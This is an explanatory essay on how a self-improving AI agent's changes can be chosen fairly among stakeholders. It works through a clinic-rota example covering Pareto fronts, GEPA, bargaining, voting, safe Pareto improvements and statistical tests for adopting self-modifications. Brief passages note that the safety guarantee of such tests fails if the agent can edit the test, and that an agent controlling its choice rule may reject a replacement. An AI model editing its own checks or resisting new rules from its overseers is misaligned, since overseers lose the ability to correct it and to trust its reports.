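Suppose the clinic has three possible rotas for Anna and Ben, two members of the night staff. The first gives Anna 0 points and Ben 10, the second gives them 4 each, and the third gives Anna 10 and Ben 0. All three are Pareto-optimal. If Anna's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted sums are:

- (0, 10): 10(1 − w)
- (4, 4): 4
- (10, 0): 10w

Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme rotas always scores at least 5. No choice of weights can select the compromise. As Anna's weight rises from 0 to 1, the selected rota switches directly from giving Ben everything to giving Anna everything.

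This happens because (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes when the scores are plotted against each other. A compromise at (6, 6) would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum under equal weights. The clinic's A, B and C don't have this problem, since each has the highest weighted sum for some weights. But an engineer who looks for good trade-offs by trying different weights will never find a compromise like (4, 4).

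Maximin selects (4, 4), and so does the Chebyshev distance with equal weights, because neither person falls more than 6 points short of the ideal of 10. With suitable weights, the Chebyshev distance can select any Pareto-optimal option. If the ideal point is slightly above every party's best score and each party's weight is 1 divided by its shortfall under that option, the option's distance is exactly 1. Another option can have a distance of 1 or less only if it is at least as good for every party, which Pareto optimality rules out unless the two options have identical scores.

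### Tossing a coin between the extremes

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that the clinic should toss a coin between the extreme rotas. Anna and Ben could then expect 5 points each instead of 4. Hayes and colleagues report that, for other fronts too, if random choices are acceptable, the options that weighted sums select can be mixed to serve any preference over average results as well as the full front does.

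After the toss, though, one of the two gets nothing. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between applying a utility function to the average scores and averaging the utilities of the actual results. Suppose the clinic judges a rota by the lower of the two scores. The coin toss is worth 5 by the first method, because both average scores are 5, and 0 by the second, because one score is 0 whichever way the coin lands. The compromise is worth 4 by either method.

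The appropriate method depends on how often the choice recurs. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival, and who can therefore plan for a good average, but a commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every journey to go well. If the clinic tossed the coin every week, Anna and Ben would each probably average about 5 points over a year. The clinic could also alternate the rotas. But patients who have only one chance at a treatment would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and a town below a dam can't accept a policy that might open all the gates, even if its average result is good.

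If the points are utilities, Anna and Ben both prefer the toss, so a clinic that still chose (4, 4) would overrule them for the sake of equality, which Harsanyi's theorem rules out.

### Choosing after the search

In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used trip-planning agents to test the idea of searching first and choosing later. The agent makes seven attempts at each request. After the first, a language model rewrites the agent's instructions in two rounds. Each round produces three new sets of instructions, one to improve the task score, one to improve the quality of the agent's steps, and one to reduce safety risk. The system keeps a set of non-dominated attempts to build on. To choose the final answer, it uses the first attempt's task score and risk as floors, rejecting any attempt that is worse on either. It then ranks the rest lexicographically, by the quality of the steps,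 then risk, then task score.

With the model Gemma-4-31B, the average results over 180 requests were:

| Attempt | Task score | Quality of steps | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Chosen after a search that used an equal-weight sum | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
| MOAE, chosen by the rule above | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, highest task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
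| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |

The last three rows come from the same search. Someone who cared most about safety could choose the lowest-risk attempts without running the search again, but would have to accept a lower task score than the first attempt's. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) attributes losses of this kind partly to methods that make safety and helpfulness compete within a single sum. In this search, the conflict remained even though the system kept the scores separate. With Gemma, only 13.9% of requests produced a revised attempt that beat the first on all three objectives.

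Jiang and colleagues found that MOAE beat the equal-weight search on task score and quality of steps with all three language models they tried. But they tested only one set of weights, and the two searches also differed in how they produced revisions. The system revises its instructions separately for each request, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent kept its changes.

### GEPA's prompt evolution

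Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, apply Pareto selection to lasting changes. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves an AI system's prompts and leaves the model's weights alone. It divides its training tasks into a set for learning and a set for comparing candidates, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a candidate and run it on a few learning tasks.
2. Show a language model the record of what happened, including any error messages, and have it rewrite one of the candidate's prompts.
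3. Run the new version on the same tasks. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on every comparison task.

To pick a candidate, GEPA finds the candidates with the best score on each comparison task. It removes any that another candidate dominates, then draws one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that candidate has the best score.

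Suppose there are four comparison tasks. Prompt P solves the first three, Q solves the first two, and R solves only the fourth. GEPA discards Q because P solves the same two tasks and one more. It then builds on P three quarters of the time and on R one quarter. A search that always built on the prompt with the highest average would never pick R, even though R is the only one that solves the fourth task.

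Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, changing only how the system picked candidates. The average score rose from 48.8 to 54.9 when the system always built on the best candidate, to 54.0 when it kept the best four, and to 61.3 with GEPA's method. In one run, the search that always took the best candidate found one improvement early on, then used the rest of its budget without finding another.

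GEPA uses the Pareto front to guide its search, but when the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the comparison tasks.

### Tasks are not stakeholders

In GEPA, each objective on the front is a task, such as one question or one maths problem. If the clinic used GEPA with 100 scheduling problems and scored each solution by how well it served management and patients, the front would have 100 objectives, but none would measure the effect on the night staff. A version that ruined their evenings would survive if it had the best score on one of the 100 problems, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the harm.

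Other recent methods also use "Pareto" in this sense. *SkillSmith* (2026), which improves an agent's skills and tools together, compares candidates task by task, much as GEPA does. *SpecForge* (2026), a method for coding agents, compares pass rates on different parts of a program, because a change that fixes one part may break another. *SkillMOO* (2026) evolves sets of written instructions for coding agents and uses non-dominated sorting on two objectives, the share of tests passed and the cost. Whoever pays for the agent cares about both, but neither measures what happens to anyone else. *Hyperagents* (2026), whose agents can also edit their own improvement procedure, has an archive but no Pareto front. It selects parents by a single performance score, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

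The same methods could treat each stakeholder's interests as a separate objective. *optimize_anything* (2026), which uses GEPA's search, can build the Pareto front from tasks, separate measures of each result, or both. The clinic could supply one measure for management, one for patients and one for the night staff. But it would first have to find a way to measure how well a rota serves the night staff, which the software can't do.

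"Objectives are not agents", as Hayes and colleagues put it, so a list of things people care about isn't a list of parties. The night staff may care about notice, rest between shifts and total hours, while management and patients may both care about full use of rooms. If the clinic had three objectives for room use and one for rest, giving every objective equal weight would favour management even if nobody had decided that it should. The clinic could avoid this by first combining each party's objectives, though the members of a party may disagree about how.

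### When nearly everything is on the front

With twenty objectives, over 99% of the options in Allmendinger and colleagues' artificial problems were Pareto-optimal, so a search for the front would discard almost nothing. Sorting candidates into fronts gives the search little direction when nearly all of them are in the first front. Selection then depends mostly on crowding distance, which favors unusual versions whether or not they are good.

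People would also have too many options. Osika and colleagues say that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, and that comparing trade-offs can be overwhelming even with three or four. Charts and clustering software can reduce the number of solutions people have to look at, but whoever designs the shortlist influences the choice.

A clinic willing to compare points between parties could discard more versions. Hayes and colleagues describe a test called Lorenz dominance, in which it doesn't matter which party gets each score. The clinic sorts a version's scores from lowest to highest and records the lowest score, the sum of the lowest two, and the sum of all three. One version Lorenz-dominates another if it is at least as high on all of these totals and higher on at least one.

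| Version | Lowest score | Lowest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 85 | 155 |
| B | 50 | 101 | 153 |
| C | 48 | 108 | 168 |

C Lorenz-dominates A, so A can be eliminated without anyone setting weights. The test doesn't rank B against C, because B has the higher lowest score and C has the higher totals.

### Who makes the choice?

A front gives no party a say in which version the clinic adopts. If management decides alone, it can still choose A over C. The night staff could at least show that C would have given them 18 more points than A and management 10 fewer. That might help them if they had a union or a sympathetic director, but they couldn't stop the change.

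One of Osika and colleagues' examples is managing four reservoirs in the Nile Basin, where Ethiopia's dam could reduce the water that reaches Sudan and Egypt. The objectives include generating hydroelectric power in Ethiopia and Egypt and limiting water shortages in Egypt and Sudan. A search can show how each policy for releasing water would affect each country, but the countries still have to agree on one.

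A self-improving agent makes this harder because it keeps producing new versions. A reservoir policy may last twenty years, but a clinic's agent could have a new front every week, so the clinic would soon want to replace its meetings with a fixed rule.

### Objectives nobody listed

If nobody thinks of the nearby hospital, the front is computed without an objective for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it impractical to give an AI system a complete list of what people care about, and splitting a score into parts doesn't add what the list left out. A version that overloads the hospital's emergency department can therefore be on the clinic's front, and every rule in the table above could select it.

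Separate objectives make an omission easier to repair. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a city's traffic and treats pollution as one objective. When people look at a map of the results, they see high pollution around a school, so they split the objective into pollution overall and pollution near sensitive places. They can then search again without first working out new weights for everything else.

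The clinic could add the hospital in the same way, but by then the agent may have thrown away the versions that were best for the hospital. For example, B, at (52, 51, 50), would have dominated a version at (51, 50, 50) that sent nobody to the emergency department, because nobody was measuring emergency visits yet. The agent should therefore keep a record of dominated versions too, so that the clinic can score them again when the list changes.

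### Is a fixed rule just another utility function?

Suppose the clinic does adopt a fixed rule for choosing from the front. Critics can say that it has gone to a lot of trouble to end up with a single utility function. Any rule that ranks a finite number of versions consistently is equivalent to giving each version a number and choosing the highest. This is true even of a lexicographic rule if results are certain and scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100. To put management first and patients second, the clinic could simply maximise

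10,201 × management + 101 × patients + night staff

because no gain to patients and the night staff can add up to more than 10,200.

Some rules don't fit this description. The Chebyshev distance with a moving ideal point can rank C above A one day and A above C the next, which is a drawback. Maximin applied to average scores isn't an expected utility either, since it values the coin toss between Anna's and Ben's extreme rotas at 5 but each possible result at 0. But the critics are right about the final choice for most rules a clinic is likely to use.

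A single score can be a poor guide to the search even when it is the right basis for the final choice. GEPA picks its final prompt by average score but keeps a varied set of prompts while it searches. It found much better prompts than methods that also used the average to decide which prompts to build on. So even a clinic that is certain of its utility function may do better if its agent keeps a varied set of versions during the search.

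Keeping the scores separate also lets the clinic change the rule later without repeating the search. If its managers decide that a floor of 45 for the night staff is too low, they can raise it to 50 and switch from C to B the same day. An agent that had searched with the old rule alone might have thrown B away. But the clinic loses this advantage if the agent controls the rule, because an agent that judges a new rule by the old one may reject the new one.

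## The case for letting the parties bargain or vote over changes

Any rule for choosing from the Pareto front determines how much the night staff may lose so that the others can gain, and the night staff may have had no say in writing it. The clinic could instead let the parties settle such trade-offs themselves, by a procedure they have all accepted. C would then be the right version if that procedure selected it, and nobody would have to decide for the parties how many of management's points make up for one point lost by the night staff.

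The case for bargaining or voting is also practical. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as companies or states, that might build one AI system to serve them both. Critch doubts that everyone would accept any single ethical principle for running it. If the parties can't agree on what it should do, each may get its own system, and the two systems will compete. Without a shared system, it would no longer matter whose values it should have served.

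### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for what bargainers should agree on. It depends on the fallback, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. If dᵢ is party i's fallback, the parties set aside every version that leaves anyone below it. From the rest, they choose the version v with the highest product of gains:

(u₁(v) − d₁) × (u₂(v) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(v) − dₙ)

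Suppose that without an agreement the clinic would switch the agent off and draw up its rotas by hand, which would give each party 40 points.

| Version | Management's gain | Patients' gain | Night staff's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A | 30 | 15 | −10 | Ruled out |
| B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 1,320 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 8 | 3,200 |

The parties would agree on C. The night staff would have 2 points fewer than under the incumbent but 8 more than without an agreement.

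Nash showed that, if the scores are utilities and the parties may also choose by lottery, maximizing the product of gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The result must be Pareto-optimal, and the rule must treat parties in identical positions identically. The result must not depend on the zero point or unit of anyone's scale, and it must not change when an option the parties would not have chosen is removed.

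The condition about scales means that multiplying the night staff's scores and fallback by ten does not change which version is chosen, because every product grows tenfold. The condition about removed options is useful when an agent keeps generating versions. Adding a version at (100, 0, 0) made the Chebyshev rule switch from C to A, but it does not change the choice here as long as the fallback stays the same.

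The result depends heavily on the fallback. With a fallback of 0 for everyone, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms, which rose for the first two of the six small updates. With a fallback of 40, even the first update lowers the product, from 1,000 to 910. If the fallback is the incumbent, no party can lose anything, as under the Pareto test, and the night staff can block C.

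A self-improving agent may also change the fallback. After several years, the clinic may have nobody left who can draw up a rota by hand, so going without the agent would be worse for everyone than before. The parties who would suffer most without it would then be in the weakest position to object to the next change.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem gives each party a fixed weight. Critch shows that parties who disagree about what will happen can do better if the weights change.

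In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. Each knows what the other believes.

A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights always halves the cake, and each half is worth 20 to the person who gets it. But they could tell the robot to give the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each is 90% confident of the color that favors them, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this to halving the cake.

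No other fixed weights do as well. If Alice has less than a third of the weight, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake, and if she has more than two thirds, she always gets it. Even when ties leave the robot free to choose, at least one of the two people expects less than 27.

The general result concerns policies, which specify what the agent will do after everything it might observe. To decide whether a policy is Pareto-optimal, each party judges it by its own beliefs before the agent starts. Critch's proof for two parties has three steps:

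1. The parties can mix policies by lottery, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂] for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. E₁ is the expected value according to the first party's beliefs and E₂ according to the second's.
2. This sum is also the expected utility of an agent in an imaginary world where a hidden coin decides whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. The coin picks the first party with probability w₁ and the second with probability w₂.
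3. In that world, the best policy treats each observation as evidence about the coin and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

After observing o, the agent therefore chooses the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o) E₁[u₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[u₂ | o, a]

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the parties gave to o, taking the agent's earlier actions into account. The agent evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and it shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

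Suppose Alice and Bob start with a weight of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it is worth 20. If the parties have the same beliefs, they always give the observations the same probability, so the weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct.

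At the clinic, suppose management thinks there is a 90% chance that demand for late appointments will rise, while the night staff think there is a 10% chance. For simplicity, this example leaves out the patients and assumes that each version's scores are the same whether or not demand rises. With fixed, equal weights, the agent adopts C, which scores 60 for management and 48 for the night staff. With shifting weights, it waits to see whether demand rises, and adopts A if it does and B if it doesn't. Management expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 52 = 68.2 from this policy, and the night staff expect 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. By the parties' own beliefs, management does better than under C and the night staff do equally well.

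### Would the losing party keep to the agreement?

If demand does rise, the agent adopts A and the night staff end up with 30 points. They accepted that risk when they thought it was unlikely, and without such bets both parties might have to accept a worse agreement. But the night staff would get 40 points if the clinic switched the agent off, so they now have a reason to end the agreement if they can.

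In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) looked at how such an agreement appears to the loser. Their agent moved around a grid with two goals. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so a move would fail 20% of the time.

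When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. By then, the record was about six times as likely under the first party's beliefs as under the second's. When the ground was slippery, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero.

Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point on the route to estimate the reward the losing party would expect from then on. That party, which wanted goal 2, remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then the party's expected reward fell sharply. The researchers note that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The simulated parties had no way to leave, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would.

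A party that loses a bet may also lose more than it meant to stake. Because the night staff were wrong about demand for appointments, they would have less influence over later decisions about rest between shifts. If management won a second bet at the same odds, its weight would rise from 90% to almost 99%. Management would probably win more often than the night staff because it can see the booking figures.

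Critch acknowledges part of this problem. The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already had the chance to learn from them, which is unrealistic if one party has made observations that the other hasn't. Critch suggests the party with the extra observations might trade that information for more influence. The clinic could also set a minimum weight for each party, but the parties would usually lose some of the gains they expected from their bets.

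The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A policy that serves management alone is Pareto-optimal, as Critch points out, but the night staff would have no reason to agree to it. The parties still have to bargain over the weights, and what they accept will depend partly on what they would get without an agreement.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties may also disagree about how the bargaining would turn out. If management and the night staff each expect to win, neither will accept a compromise. The safe Pareto improvements mentioned earlier avoid this problem by changing how the parties bargain, so that neither does worse than it would have otherwise.

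Suppose management and the night staff each send a software negotiator to settle a dispute over the rota. A negotiator can press its demands or give way, and it can work through lawyers or a mediator. If only one of them uses lawyers, its side gets 70 points and the other gets 10. Using lawyers and pressing is therefore always better than using the mediator, so by default both use lawyers. The possible results, with management's points first, are:

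| Choice | Both use lawyers | Both use the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | (20, 20) | (40, 40) |
| Only management's negotiator presses | (60, 40) | (62, 42) |
| Only the night staff's negotiator presses | (40, 60) | (42, 62) |
| Both give way | (48, 48) | (50, 50) |

The two principals (the parties the negotiators represent) can jointly change the negotiators' instructions. Under the new instructions, each negotiator must use the mediator but choose between pressing and giving way as if the results were those in the lawyers' column. The negotiators then make the same choices with the mediator that they would have made with lawyers, so both principals gain at least 2 points, and nobody has to predict whether the negotiators will press.

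Requiring the mediator would not give the same guarantee. Each side would lose less in a deadlock, so the negotiators might press more often. Suppose each presses just often enough that the other does equally well by pressing or giving way. The principals would then average 45 points with lawyers but only about 43 with the mediator. The guarantee therefore requires the negotiators to act on numbers that differ from what their principals get. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains that in this approach an improvement is judged by the principals' preferences, which are usually unrelated to the utility functions their representatives act on.

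In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) achieve a similar result with programs that renegotiate. The programs first compute what they would have done by default. If that outcome is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for at least one side and worse for neither.

### When do safe improvements exist?

Each principal can rely on changed instructions only if it can check that the other's representative follows them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this requires a lot of insight into how the representative decides, which is probably unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds. They study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do.

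One approach is to promise not to take certain actions. This can work, but finding out whether a suitable promise exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case.

Another is a token game, in which the parties write down their choices, reveal them together and then do what they had agreed those choices would mean. In the rota dispute, management and the night staff could write "press" or "give way" themselves and use the mediator's results unless both wrote "press". If both did, they would draw lots, with a 90% chance of the lawyers' result and a 10% chance of the mediator's, which gives each side 22 points on average. Every result is exactly 2 points better than with lawyers, so neither side has a new reason to press.

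If the parties can prove what they would have done by default, they can agree on a replacement for each result. A safe improvement then exists whenever some possible default result is not Pareto-optimal. Token games work in fewer cases. With two parties, a token game can't help if the default could lead to two or more Pareto-optimal results. If there were no mediator, (60, 40) and (40, 60) would both be Pareto-optimal, so a token game could not improve on the lawyers.

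Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the parties promise to pay each other, to waste some of their own gains, or to pay an outsider who has bought the right to the payments. Selling to an outsider works in almost every game in which the total varies. In the dispute without a mediator, the parties could sell a contract that pays 60 if both sides press and 4 if both give way, the amounts by which those totals fall short of 100. The parties would arrange a result worth 100 every time, pay the contract's holder, divide the rest as the default result would have, and share the sale price. Only the buyer would need to estimate how likely each result is.

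They also tested how often improvements exist in 350,000 random games for two players, with between three and nine actions each:

| Method | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Changed instructions | 6.4% |
| Agreement on a single result | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game with promises to waste gains | 10.6% |
| Changed instructions with payments | 12.1% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

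Payments make a large difference, but in 71% of the games that token games with payments improved, only one player could gain. The other player would be no worse off but would have little reason to take part. Random games are also weak evidence of how often real disputes have the right structure.

If several safe improvements exist, the parties must still choose one. The 2026 paper treats this as another bargaining problem, with the original game as the fallback, and uses Nash's solution to measure how much each player would have to concede. Payments made that problem harder because players could divide the gains in more ways. A safe improvement also preserves the existing balance of power. If management would have won 60 to 40 with lawyers, it still wins 62 to 42 with the mediator.

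### Voting with simulated stakeholders

Voting takes less negotiation, since each party only has to rank the candidates. Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, built a system that uses votes to guide an evolutionary search. It looks for written strategies, such as a policy proposal or a plan for siting infrastructure, rather than changes to an agent. But an agent could use the same steps to choose among versions of itself:

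1. A language model writes several strategies and revises some of them to fix weaknesses.
2. Simulated stakeholders rank all the strategies.
3. The system scores each strategy by a weighted Borda count and deducts points for excessive length.
4. It copies some of the strategies, favouring those with high scores, and has the model adapt each copy to a particular group or objective.
5. It keeps the best strategies and repeats the process.

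With k strategies, the Borda score of strategy x is

B(x) = Σ wⱼ (k − rankⱼ(x))

where rankⱼ(x) is its position in stakeholder j's ranking and wⱼ is that stakeholder's influence. The weights add up to 1. With equal influence for the clinic's three parties, C wins, as in the earlier Borda count. A would beat C only if management had more than half of the total influence.

Tanugula and colleagues compared Lark with 13 other systems on 30 invented scenarios. Two automated judges, both using the same language model, scored the answers out of 50. After five rounds of evolution, Lark averaged 29.4, compared with 23.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model it was built on. When simple averaging replaced the ranked vote, the score fell to 27.0. OpenAI's o3 scored 28.8 and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 27.9, and neither score differed significantly from Lark's.

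These scores don't show whether people would accept the outcome. The judges assessed whether an answer covered every stakeholder's concerns and was realistic, specific, clear and within the stated limits. They did not consult any stakeholders, and no real person voted. Tanugula and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they still need to test Lark on real problems, with more models and larger groups of stakeholders.

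Even a vote by real people may not protect the night staff. If each party has one vote and the majority decides, management and patients can pass all six small updates two to one. Majority votes between the incumbent and each new candidate can also cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. For example, (40, 60, 50) beats (60, 50, 40), (50, 40, 60) beats (40, 60, 50), and (60, 50, 40) beats (50, 40, 60), each by two votes to one.

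### Misreporting preferences

A party at the clinic could easily manipulate the voting method of Tanugula and colleagues, which they say is robust to strategic manipulation. Management's true ranking is A, C, B, incumbent. If it instead reports A, incumbent, B, C, A gets 5 points, B and the incumbent get 4.5 each, and C gets 4. A wins, management's score rises by 10, and the night staff's score is 30 instead of 48. If the night staff expected this, they could prevent it by ranking C first, although they prefer B.

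The clinic can't solve this by finding a better voting rule. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from three or more possible winners, based only on rankings and without using chance. Under every such rule, either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences. The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise, and a voter needs to know roughly how the others will vote to use them.

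The theorem doesn't apply to a single majority vote between the incumbent and one candidate, because there are only two options. But a self-improving agent holds a series of such votes. Suppose C comes up first, and management knows that A will come next and that rejected candidates won't return. Management can vote against C along with the night staff, who honestly prefer the incumbent to C, and then pass A with the patients' support.

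Bargaining has a similar weakness. Critch observes that a party may exaggerate its fallback to get a better deal. Suppose the night staff claim that they would have 47.5 points without an agreement, when they would really have 40. The product of gains is then 200 for C and 330 for B, so they get B and keep their 50 points. But if they claim 49 and management claims 55, every version leaves someone below their claimed fallback. If neither gives in, the clinic switches the agent off and everyone gets 40.

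Simulated stakeholders would not plan such tactics unless somebody told them to, but whoever writes their instructions could do that. The model might also misjudge what the night staff want, and the night staff would not have agreed to the outcome.

### Unequal power and the cost of vetoes

Bargaining favours parties that can do without an agreement. Suppose that, if talks failed, management could replace the night staff with agency workers, leaving management with 58 points, patients with 45 and the present night staff with 10. Of the four versions, only A and C give every party at least its fallback. The product of gains is 12 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 for A and 2 × 15 × 38 = 1,140 for C, so Nash's solution selects A. The night staff get 18 points fewer than before because their bargaining position is weaker, although the versions are the same.

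Defenders of bargaining can reply that management would walk away from a procedure that ignored its alternatives, leaving the night staff with only 10 points. That makes A better for the night staff than being replaced, but it doesn't show that A is fair. People who object to the result can try to change the fallback, for instance through a contract that forbids the clinic from replacing the night staff over a rota dispute. This requires some authority outside the bargaining, as does correcting an unfair starting point under the Pareto test.

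The right to keep the incumbent protects a weak party best, but it gives every party a veto and blocks C. A fallback worse than the incumbent weakens the veto without removing it, since any party can still refuse to agree. Every additional party adds to the delays and hold-outs that vetoes cause.

The parties could avoid most of this by bargaining once over the rule the agent will follow, as Critch's parties do when they choose a policy in advance. The agent could then adopt changes without asking them. But a party that had lost its influence through wrong predictions could not refuse the next change. The clinic could let any party reopen the agreement once a year. This would limit how long a bad bargain could last, but would bring back the risk of deadlock each time.

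## Can a loss to one party be detected before a change is adopted?

The clinic's table gives exact scores for each version, but a real clinic would have to estimate them from trials. A version that seems to leave the night staff at 50 might really leave them at 46. Nobody can veto, bargain over or claim compensation for that loss until someone notices it. Catching a small loss before the agent adopts a change can take thousands of comparisons, and no automatic test can catch every loss without also rejecting some good changes.

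### Testing a candidate on fresh tasks

An agent that tries many candidates will find some that score well by luck. The Gödel machine rules this out by requiring a proof for each change. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues require statistical evidence instead:

1. The agent proposes candidates, screens them on development tasks if it wants to, and picks one. From then on, neither the candidate nor the incumbent may change until the test is over.
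2. The test sets aside a small probability of error for this attempt. For the kth attempt, this is αₖ.
3. Both versions attempt the same fresh tasks, drawn at random. If scores run from 0 to 1, the difference X between the two scores on a task lies between −1 and 1.
4. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the differences favour it strongly enough.
5. The test records the attempt, which uses up its share of the error budget even if the candidate fails.

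In the simplest version, the number of tasks n is fixed in advance, and the candidate passes if

X̄ − √( 2 ln(1/αₖ) / n ) > 0

where X̄ is the average difference. The amount subtracted is an allowance for luck. It is large enough that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes with a probability of at most αₖ.

If each test carried a 5% risk of passing a worthless candidate, and the tests were independent, an agent that tried 80 worthless candidates in a row could have a 98% chance of adopting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total allowed risk δ among all the attempts, for example by giving the k-th attempt a share αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are, so the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. This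 holds even if the agent uses earlier results to design later candidates, but not if it can edit the test.

A second version of the test can stop early. It works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets a fixed fraction λ of the money on the candidate at each task, so that a difference of X multiplies the money by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/αₖ coins is at most αₖ. The test can therefore check the total after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the total reaches that level (40 coins on the first attempt).

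### How well does the test work?

Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Versions of the program differed only in the number of intervals, and a version's score was the share of 36 problems it solved within a set tolerance. Because the researchers could calculate every score exactly, they knew which adoptions were mistakes. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each, with these results at the looser of two tolerances:

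| Rule | Runs with at least one false adoption | Problems solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight tasks only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a full test with a 5% risk each time | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a full test with a shared error budget | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every candidate | None | 47.2% | 0 |

The test with a shared budget prevented every false adoption, but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. With no errors in 2,000 runs, the true error rate could still be up to about 0.2%. The test without a shared budget did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations, so most of the benefit here came from the fresh tasks. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone produced no errors, so the full test only added evaluations.

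The shared budget made more difference in simulations where some candidates had no effect. It reduced the share of runs with a false adoption from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. When the largest possible gain was 0.10, the agent adopted about 0.3 improvements per run with the shared budget and 1.3 without it.

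The test is least likely to accept a real gain on later attempts, because they get the smallest shares of the allowed risk. With at most 512 observations, it had a 28.7% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 at a 5% risk, but only a 4.6% chance at the share left for the tenth attempt. No other test could have exceeded 14.6% with that share and the same number of observations.

The researchers also used the method to train an image classifier. The first candidate passed and raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but showed no gain in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the incumbent stayed.

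None of this helps a party that the score leaves out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair a misspecified objective. If the clinic scores versions by the average for management and patients, A does improve the score, from 50 to 62.5. About 1,500 paired observations would give A at least a 90% chance of adoption on the first attempt, and more evidence would only raise that chance.

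### A separate test for each party

The clinic could instead test each party's score separately and adopt a candidate only if nobody loses, but no finite amount of noisy data can establish that a party has lost nothing. A loss of a thousandth of a point produces almost the same data as no change, so a test that rarely accepts any loss, however small, must also rarely accept a change that leaves the party unaffected. Because B leaves the night staff at exactly 50, a test with a 5% risk of accepting a loss would reject B about 95% of the time, even though B is the only candidate that passes the Pareto test.

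The usual solution is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the testers agree to treat as no loss. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such margins. An experiment might test whether a change increases the time people spend listening to music without reducing podcast listening by more than the margin.

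For the clinic, let ε be the margin on a scale from 0 to 1, and let X̄ᵢ be the average difference for party i. That party's test passes if

X̄ᵢ − √( 2 ln(1/α) / n ) > −ε

and the candidate needs every party's test to pass. This doesn't require a smaller α for each test. If a change takes more than the margin from the night staff, the agent can adopt it only if the night staff's own test wrongly passes, which has a probability of at most α. The other tests can only make adoption less likely.

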